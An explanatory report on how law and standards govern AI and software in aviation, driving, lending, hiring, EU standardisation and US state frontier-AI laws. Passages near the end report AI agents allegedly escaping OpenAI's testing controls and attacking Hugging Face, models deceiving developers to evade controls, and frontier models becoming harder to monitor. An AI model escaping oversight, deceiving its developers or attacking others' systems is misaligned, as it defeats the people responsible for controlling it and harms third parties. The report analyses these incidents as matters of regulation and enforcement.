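Test flights cannot confirm that an aircraft meets the strictest target, less than one failure in a billion hours. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 300 years for that fleet. For physical parts, engineers can calculate the risk from known failure rates and reduce it by adding backups. Software does not wear out as parts do, so regulators look at how carefully the manufacturer developed it. Both agencies accept a voluntary standard for this, DO-178C. The standard is stricter for software whose failure would be more severe, and engineers must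 trace each software requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it.

This method is poorly suited to software trained on data. For example, if a model used a camera to find the runway and help pilots land, no engineer would have written code that defines a runway in fog, because the model would learn patterns from training images. Under DO-178C, engineers measure whether their tests have exercised all the code. A neural network runs much the same calculations on every image, so a few sunny pictures could exercise nearly all of the code without showing how the model behaves in fog. The manufacturer also needs evidence about the training data and the conditions in which the model becomes unreliable.

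EASA published its first regulatory proposal on these problems, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and opened a three-month consultation. The proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI and responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) explains that it covers AI that assists people (Level 1) and AI that works with them in a team (Level 2). The runway model would fall under one of these levels if a pilot stayed in charge. The proposal does not cover more independent systems.

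Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* points out that EASA's first text introduces generic requirements, which do not depend on a particular technology, instead of adapting existing regulations. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to specific fields of aviation. Until EASA completes that work, manufacturers have a good idea of the topics they must cover but are less sure what evidence will be enough for a particular aircraft.

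The FAA set out its approach in a 2024 roadmap, which does not set rules. The agency plans to work within the existing certification system, use industry standards and start with lower-risk applications. The roadmap separates models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service. A fixed model is easier to certify because the version that flies is the one engineers tested, whereas the behaviour of a model that keeps learning could change after the FAA has approved it.

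## Rules enforced after release in driving, lending and hiring

Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, an American carmaker can put new driving software on the road without a federal regulator's prior approval. Lenders and employers don't need permission to use a model on applicants either. All of them must still follow the law, but regulators usually act only after someone has found a breach, so enforcement depends heavily on who can detect one.

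### Self-certification and crash reports

Vehicles on sale in the United States must by law meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover things such as brakes, lights and airbags. Each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles comply, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, later buys and tests some models. A company with an unusual design, such as a car without a steering wheel, can apply for an exemption. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the agency decided in April 2025 to expand its exemption programme. Some states add their own conditions. California, for example, requires a permit for driverless cars.

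The federal standards contain no test of whether software recognises a school bus or a flooded road, so the duty to deal with defects matters more for driving software. A manufacturer that learns of a defect posing an unreasonable safety risk must tell NHTSA within five working days and fix it free of charge, even if the vehicle meets every standard.

NHTSA also requires crash reports from the companies named in its 2021 Standing General Order. The order applies to automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and to some driver-assistance systems, which steer and control the speed while a human supervises.

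PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists the main conditions for reporting a crash. The system must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, and the crash must have had a serious result, such as a death, a trip to hospital or an airbag going off. The 30-second window prevents a company from leaving out a crash just because its software handed control back to the driver moments before impact.

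The version of the order in force since June 2025 requires fewer crash reports on driver assistance. For example, if a car with such a system hits a barrier and has to be towed, the manufacturer no longer has to report the crash if nobody goes to hospital and no airbag opens. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, criticised this change and argued that the government should have strengthened the programme to give regulators the data they need.

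Companies can also break the rule by leaving out details. In October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The Cruise car then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first reports to NHTSA, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

### How Waymo came to recall its software

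The crash reports could not have revealed a fault that NHTSA investigated in 2025, because driving past a stopped school bus is not a crash. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* recounts that an Atlanta television station broadcast video in September of a driverless Waymo taxi going around a stopped school bus. Michigan Public (2025) reports that NHTSA opened its investigation in response to a media report. By 17 October it was examining how the cars behaved near school buses and whether they could follow the traffic laws that protect those buses.

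Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had updated the software in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025). Three days later, the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo alleging that its cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times that school year. The Washington Times reports that five of these incidents happened after Waymo told the district that an update had solved the problem. In one case, the district said, a car passed a bus moments after a student crossed in front of it.

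The five later incidents may have happened before Waymo finished its update on 17 November, so they don't prove that the final version failed. But they suggest that Waymo told the district too soon that it had fixed the fault.

On 3 December NHTSA sent Waymo a list of questions to answer by 20 January. Two days later the company announced a voluntary recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused Texas authorities' request to suspend its service in school districts because it believed its recent fixes were good enough. Good Morning America reported no injuries linked to the incidents.

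Waymo filed the formal notice on 10 December. According to the company's description of the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could set off again before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm.

Waymo finished the repair about three weeks before it filed the recall, and no car had to go back to a garage. The filing still had some value because it put a public description of the defect on record, and NHTSA can compare any later incident with it. The recall was "voluntary" in that Waymo acted before NHTSA ordered it to, but the law requires a company to report a safety defect it knows about. A recall carries no fine itself, but a company that hides a defect or delays a recall risks a civil penalty of roughly $28,000 per violation, up to about $139 million for a related series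 of violations.

A company may recall software before it has a permanent fix, as Waymo did in May 2026. On faster roads, a Waymo car might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In the meantime, Waymo restricted where and when the cars could drive in bad weather and updated their maps. NHTSA (2026) accepted the filing but required an amended report describing the final remedy. Between 16 and 29 June, Waymo updated every vehicle capable of driving without a human to address another fault, which involved construction zones (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

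Enforcing rules after release allows very fast repairs, particularly by a company that owns its whole fleet. Waymo did not have to wait for NHTSA to review its new software, whereas the maker of an X-ray model needs the FDA to agree to a significant change or to a plan for making it. But the public may be the first to discover a fault. There are witnesses, and often cameras, when a car makes a mistake near a school bus, but a subtler mistake on an empty road may leave no evidence outside the company's own records.

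### Reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must usually tell loan applicants its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Its reasons for a refusal "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action", as WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements* quotes the regulation. Bankers Compliance's *CFPB Issues Adverse Action Circular* notes that the regulation also addresses vague explanations, such as a reference to the lender's internal policies. Applicants who get a specific reason can correct a mistake in their records or pay off a debt before they apply again.

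Finding the principal reason for a denial is fairly easy with a traditional scorecard. Suppose a lender requires 200 points, and an applicant gets 50 for payment history, 60 for existing debts and 70 for income, for a total of 180. Applicants who only just passed averaged 80, 65 and 60 on the same factors. The rejected applicant is 30 points behind them on payment history, 5 behind on debts and 10 ahead on income, so payment history is the principal reason. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts this kind of comparison, though lenders can use other methods.

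A machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs doesn't assign a fixed number of points to each one, so the effect of one late payment may depend on the applicant's income, debts and length of credit history. Lenders can estimate how much each input contributed, for example by changing one at a time and running the model again. But different methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and a lender may not know which is right.

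The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator of consumer lending, stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The law contains no exception for complex models, and lenders don't have to use them. A lender that can't explain its refusals must therefore find a better way to explain them or use a simpler model.

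The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It was one of 67 guidance documents the bureau withdrew at about that time. The withdrawal did not remove the duty to give reasons, because the circular only interpreted the Act and Regulation B. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed to narrow other parts of the regulation, including liability for policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group, but it did not propose to change that duty. Lenders have lost an official explanation of how the law applies to complex models. The withdrawal may also signal that the bureau is less interested in enforcing the law.

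Complaints, lawsuits and inspections by regulators reveal breaches. An applicant can easily recognise a letter that gives no reason, but a false reason is much harder to detect because only the lender can compare the letter with what the model did. Applicants can sue for their losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 each, with a lower limit per person in large class actions. Regulators can also impose penalties.

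In November 2023 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million after finding that the bank had discriminated against credit card applicants it identified as Armenian American and that staff had given some of them false reasons for the refusal. Employees made those decisions, not a model, and most of the case concerned the discrimination rather than the false reasons. The $2.5 million settlement that Massachusetts reached with the student lender Earnest in July 2025 is more closely related to AI. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its automated lending model properly for unfair effects and had sent inaccurate refusal notices. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

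### Why the guidance on model risk does not bind

US banks also have guidance on model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions from a model that is wrong or misused. The 2011 version advised banks to have models checked by people who had not built them, and to keep monitoring the results. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists what they rescinded, including 1997 OCC guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

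FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is addressed to every institution the agency supervises, but the FDIC expects the guidance to matter most to those with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers AI models other than generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore applies to a machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not to a language model that summarises an applicant's documents for a loan officer.

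Even within that scope, banks don't have to follow the 2026 guidance. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC as promising that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". Bank examiners use such criticism to formally tell a bank to correct a weakness. The 2011 guidance was not law either, but examiners did criticise banks for how they managed models, so many banks treated it almost as a rule. The 2026 version is closer to NIST's voluntary framework.

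The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B bind lenders of every size, including those that are not banks. If a bank never has its lending model independently checked, it departs from good practice, but the agencies have promised not to criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. They can still use their other powers if its lending becomes unsafe. If the unchecked model leads the bank to send an applicant the wrong reason for a refusal, the bank has broken the law. This is odd, because checking the model would have been one of the best ways to prevent the breach.

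### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144 is more specific about AI than either of these regimes. An employer may not use an automated employment decision tool in the city without a bias audit and certain notices, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). DCWP began enforcing the law in July 2023.

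An independent auditor must examine the tool every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool ten business days in advance (*Pramana*, 2026). *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, reports penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. One violation that lasted a year could cost up to $547,500. The law does not specify whether to count violations by tool, job advertisement or applicant, so the maximum is unclear.

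The auditor calculates the share of each sex and ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides each share by the highest one. Suppose a tool passes 60 of 200 men (30%) and 40 of 160 women (25%) to the next stage. The impact ratio for women is 25 ÷ 30, or about 0.83. If 32 women had passed (20%), the ratio would be about 0.67. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators have long used, a hiring practice with a ratio below 0.8 deserves a closer look for discrimination.

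Local Law 144 itself sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool, although publishing it may give a rejected applicant useful evidence for a lawsuit under another law.

The calculation can also hide disparities. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance allows auditors to merge data from different jobs and even different employers. For example, a tool might select 50% of men and 30% of women for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for office jobs. If 100 men and 100 women applied for each type of job, the merged ratio would be a perfect 1.0, even though the ratio for women was 0.6 in warehouse jobs.

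The most serious weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. It applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40% of the weight, and an interview and work experience 30% each, is covered. Another employer could use the same tool, weight all three equally and not be covered. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, advises that companies can properly treat themselves as outside the law if human managers play the main role.

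### The search for audits on 391 employers' sites

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University looked for the required documents between 24 October and 9 November 2023. They acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

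| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These figures don't mean 95% of the employers broke the law. Some probably used no such tool, and others may have sent notices only to people who applied, which the students did not do. The sample leaned towards companies that hire Cornell graduates. But an employer that wrongly decided it was exempt would look the same from outside as one that used no tool. The researchers call this "null compliance", because they could count employers that followed the law but not those that broke it.

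Of the 26 employers that replied to the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City, so the law seems to have affected its behaviour, though perhaps not in the way the city intended.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which seems suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fell below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer with bad results may reasonably fear a discrimination lawsuit more than a city fine, particularly if nobody is checking for missing audits.

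### What the state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had looked at the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of the calls about hiring tools never reached DCWP.

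Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the hotline told one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. They also report that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had already identified the 32 companies DCWP checked as having published audits. The check therefore covered employers that had at least tried to comply, and left out any that used a tool and published nothing.

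DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers obey the law, since most of the test calls were misrouted. A more basic problem is that the notice may be the only way an applicant learns that a tool scored them, so an applicant who never receives one may not know there is anything to complain about.

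The agency fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised better handling of complaints, more technical help and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. But it refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. *Null Compliance* had stated that the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the state auditors concluded that the agency had this power and rarely used it.

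### An enforced case, under an older law

Enforcement actions under Local Law 144 have been rare, and the best-known penalty for an automated hiring tool came under federal law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup, alleging that it had programmed its software to automatically reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant became suspicious after a rejection, applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. The company settled in 2023 for $365,000 (*Beyond Explanation*, 2026).

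*Pramana* treats the case as establishing that older discrimination laws apply to AI hiring tools. This is slightly overstated, because a settlement does not create a precedent, though the EEOC clearly thought its powers were sufficient. The software was also very simple, and an age limit is much easier to prove than a small bias in a complicated model. Even a perfect audit under Local Law 144 would have missed the age limit, since those audits cover sex and ethnicity but not age.

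### Closing the gaps in New York

New York's law has problems with both coverage and enforcement, and the city is mostly working on enforcement. Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, took over DCWP in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has gained money, staff and a research division for complex investigations, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* says Levine's AI strategy emphasises existing laws. More inspectors could find bad audits and missing notices, but a company would still be exempt if its managers really give a tool's score no more weight than anything else.

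State legislators have proposed bills that would cover tools that play a smaller role in hiring. According to Fisher Phillips, applicants could also sue employers and the companies that develop and sell the tools. Lawsuits would help only applicants who know that a tool rejected them.

A cheaper improvement would be to require every large employer to report each year whether it uses software to score or rank applicants, and how much weight the results carry. An employer that filed nothing would then be in breach, and DCWP could punish a false statement without first proving discrimination. The driving and lending rules already avoid some of this difficulty. NHTSA names the companies that must report crashes, and a lender owes every rejected applicant an explanation whether or not it used a model. New York lets employers decide whether they are covered, then waits for complaints from applicants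 who may not know that a tool assessed them, so an employer can ignore a clear legal duty for years without anyone noticing.

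## How voluntary texts gain legal force

A legislature, court or customer can attach consequences to a voluntary text, and the EU routinely does so. Companies that ignore such a text may then be worse off than some New York employers, who ignore a binding law with little consequence.

### From a Commission request to a harmonised standard

The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or AI that helps keep a lift safe, to be appropriately accurate. It contains no accuracy figure or test and leaves those details to harmonised standards.

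The process starts with a request from the European Commission, which in May 2023 asked CEN and CENELEC to produce standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, by April 2025. A joint committee of the two bodies writes each draft, and national standards bodies comment on it and vote. Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission checks it against the request and the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it gives the standard legal effect by citing it in the EU's Official Journal.

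The first AI Act standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on quality management. It applies to organisations in any sector that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announced the standard's publication in July. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*), nearly three and a half years after the Commission's request.

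If a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows EN 18286, inspectors must presume that the company meets the Act's duty to have a quality management system, unless they find evidence that it doesn't. The presumption covers only the subject of the standard, so the company still has to show in some other way that its rankings are accurate and that it trained the software on suitable data.

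Some companies that apply harmonised standards can also avoid an outside inspection. For example, the maker of a system that identifies people by their faces can assess its own product if it has fully applied the standards. If it hasn't, or if no such standards exist, it must bring in an outside inspection body, known as a notified body. The company is free to ignore the standards, but doing so adds time and expense.

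In *James Elliott Construction*, a 2016 case about crushed stone that had damaged an Irish building, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. In 2024 it ruled that the public interest in seeing such standards can override the standards bodies' interest in selling them. In the 2016 case, the court also held that the presumption under product law did not settle whether the stone was good enough under the contract of sale. By the same reasoning, a company could satisfy AI inspectors and still owe damages to a customer whose software didn't work.

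### Late standards and a postponed law

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, the Commission can write the technical detail itself, in what the Act calls a common specification. Following one creates the same presumption of conformity as following a harmonised standard. A company that uses another method must justify it as at least equivalent, so a common specification is harder to ignore than a standard. The Commission must repeal the specification after citing a harmonised standard on the same subject.

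CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline, and in October 2025 they shortened their own procedures to catch up. The EU responded mainly by postponing the law. Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and lending moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in products such as lifts moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, describes the Act as taking full effect in 2028.

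In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that changed the dates, lawmakers blamed a compliance burden "heavier than expected" on late standards and on delays in setting up national authorities and inspection arrangements. The episode shows how much a law can come to depend on texts that nobody has to follow. Job applicants will wait another 16 months for protections that Parliament and the member states had already agreed on.

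The Commission's first proposal would have increased that dependence. The high-risk duties would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on the 2027 and 2028 dates at the latest. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead, so the duties should apply even if the remaining standards are late again. EN 18286 is mainly useful for preparation until December 2027, when the duty it helps companies meet begins to apply.

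### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The Code of Practice for AI models describes in detail how a developer can meet duties that the AI Act sets out only briefly. Unlike complying with a harmonised standard, signing the Code creates no presumption of conformity.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS, summarises those duties. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack. The Act presumes a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, whether or not the developer has signed the Code.

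A signatory can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act, while a developer that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that its own method of complying is adequate. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in another way that it meets the duties on documentation and copyright. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and that other developers may face more requests for information. It can also consider a company's commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

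The Code is stricter than the Act in places. CSIS points out that the Act allows a developer to evaluate its own model, while the Code requires an outside evaluator unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find a qualified expert. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. The Commission couldn't fine a developer that hadn't signed the Code just for departing from it by using only its own staff to evaluate a model. It would have to find that the evaluation fell short of the Act's requirements.

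Gardhouse and colleagues worry that this system leaves providers too much discretion, and that industry involvement in writing standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. The concern seems reasonable where the Act is vague. If a duty is worded as little more than "assess and mitigate" risks, the accepted way of meeting it largely determines what it means.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

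The Commission and national authorities began enforcing these parts of the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market.

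The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, since 3% of its turnover is only €3 million. The Commission can also fine a developer that ignores a formal request for information or answers it falsely.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many recent safety incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. These questions do not mean that either company broke the law.

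An open letter from several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. According to the letter, the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission needs staff and equipment to check, for example, how much computing power a company used or whether its test results are right. Without them, its strongest powers would rely on information from the companies it might want to punish.

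### How California turned safety frameworks into legal duties

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, makes some of a developer's own promises enforceable. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold for its strictest duties. The main obligations fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also explain their approach to national and international standards, but they don't have to adopt any particular standard, according to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum.

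A large developer breaches SB 53 if it does any of the following:

1. It fails to publish or send the state a required document, such as the report due when it releases a new frontier model.
2. It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models, how it manages them or whether it follows its framework.
3. It fails to report a critical safety incident.
4. It does not comply with its own safety framework.

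Each violation can cost up to $1 million, depending on its severity, and only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty in court.

Suppose a developer's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If the developer skips the test to meet a launch date, it has broken the law, even though no law required the test itself. xAI released Grok 4 without the evaluation report its framework had promised, but that was before SB 53 took effect. The same conduct now could lead to a fine.

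However, the developer decides what it promises. It can drop the outside test from its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The attorney general would also find it harder to prove a breach of a vague commitment, such as OpenAI's to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, than to prove that a company skipped a test. SB 53 therefore gives companies some reason to keep their commitments but also to make them less specific. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of a year's sales, so the publicity might hurt more.

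The reporting duty is also narrow. As passed in 2025, SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, gets around the developer's controls and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A risk is generally "catastrophic" only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. A model that breaks into another company's computers without physically hurting anyone might not meet any of these definitions. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, wanted the state to strengthen it.

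### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two much older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, so the case is not a straightforward test of SB 53. No one appears to have brought a separate case for penalties under SB 53 by early December.

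The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control, while removing safeguards from those models and missing signs that they had escaped. According to the complaint, hundreds of AI agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

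The investigation began in August. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a formal demand for information at the end of September. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. The complaint describes the company's response as mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

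The older laws give the state some advantages. SB 53 provides for penalties, but California is also asking for orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models. The unfair competition law covers misleading statements to the public even if they don't concern catastrophic risk. It also lets the state rely on breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still matter to the case. Under nuisance law, which people more often associate with pollution, the state would have to show that OpenAI's testing unreasonably interfered with the public's rights, regardless of what the company had promised. How a court will apply that idea to software is uncertain.

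### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely resembles SB 53, largely because lawmakers amended it to match. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue | The same |
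| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside evaluation of models | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they use it | The same |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's shorter deadline is probably the most useful difference. If a developer discovers an incident on a Monday, New York officials should usually hear about it by Thursday, while California officials might not hear for more than two weeks. New York is also setting up an office within its financial regulator to oversee large developers. But CSIS calls the removal of whistleblower protections a missed opportunity. This seems right, since employees may be the only people who know that a company has departed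 from its framework.

Legislators in both states considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the requirement, in New York's case after fierce opposition. According to CSIS, Illinois made outside evaluation compulsory in 2026 with SB 315, so developers that operate nationwide may end up hiring evaluators because of one state's law.

### Defences in Texas and Colorado

Texas rewards companies for following voluntary guidance instead of requiring them to publish anything. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of harmful uses, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. A company gets 60 days to correct a violation, and a violation that can't be corrected may bring a penalty of up to $200,000.

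The Texas law's defence is narrower than Fryc suggests in describing it as compliance with NIST's framework. A company can use the defence if it discovers a violation through its own internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI supplement, or with another recognised framework. Compliance alone isn't enough if the attorney general is the one who finds the violation. The law also accepts discovery through testing, feedback from other people or following state agency guidelines, so a company doesn't necessarily need NIST's guidance.

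Suppose a company's review finds that an engineer deliberately built a hiring tool to reject applicants of one religion. If the company has followed NIST's guidance in substance, it has a good argument for a defence under the Texas act. But a rejected applicant can sue under federal employment law, where the Texas defence doesn't apply. Because most of the act's prohibitions require intent, a careful company that causes harm by accident may not need the defence.

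Texas has also tied its law to a document it doesn't control. When NIST revises its generative AI supplement, the conditions for the defence change without a vote in Texas. This keeps the law up to date, but it also lets a federal agency, or a White House that tells the agency what to delete, alter the effect of a state law.

Colorado was the first state to build voluntary AI standards into a general AI law. Its 2024 AI Act required businesses that use high-risk systems to have a risk management programme based on NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something comparable. It also gave companies a defence if they followed such a framework and found and corrected the violation themselves.

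The legislature first postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. A state working group then proposed a replacement that, Fryc reports, removed the references to outside standards. The proposal had not become law when Fryc wrote, but it shows a risk for companies that adopt a standard mainly for legal protection, because legislators can remove that protection while the companies are still paying for audits.

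Montana requires operators that use AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management policy that takes outside standards into account. Under a Washington State bill, companies that follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 would be presumed to comply with the bill's rules on automated decisions. A New York bill would let the attorney general name additional standards that qualify. Phrases such as "nationally or internationally recognised" leave a company to guess whether a court will accept the framework it chose, and naming the standards would address that problem.

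### Standards as evidence in court

A court can give weight to a voluntary standard even if no legislature has mentioned it. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and judges and juries often look at industry practice to decide what was reasonable. Fryc cites *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five*, a South Carolina case about a girl who was hurt on a school playground. The appeal court held that the jury should have heard about voluntary playground safety standards, because such evidence is "often highly probative when defining a standard of care".

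The hospital that uses a language model to draft discharge letters could face the same kind of evidence. If a letter left out a drug allergy and the patient became seriously ill, the patient's lawyer could point out that NIST advises testing a system in conditions close to real use. The hospital would have to explain why if it had done no such tests. If it had tested the system, trained its doctors to check drafts and monitored errors, it could cite the same guidance in its defence.

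The hospital's records could also hurt it in court. If managers had identified missed allergies as the system's most serious risk and accepted that risk to save money, the patient's lawyer would want to show the jury that document. Some companies might decide it is safer not to write such risks down, but a hospital that never considered an obvious danger would also look careless.

Following common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court still held the two tugs' owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. This matters for AI, where common practice is recent and many companies do very little testing.

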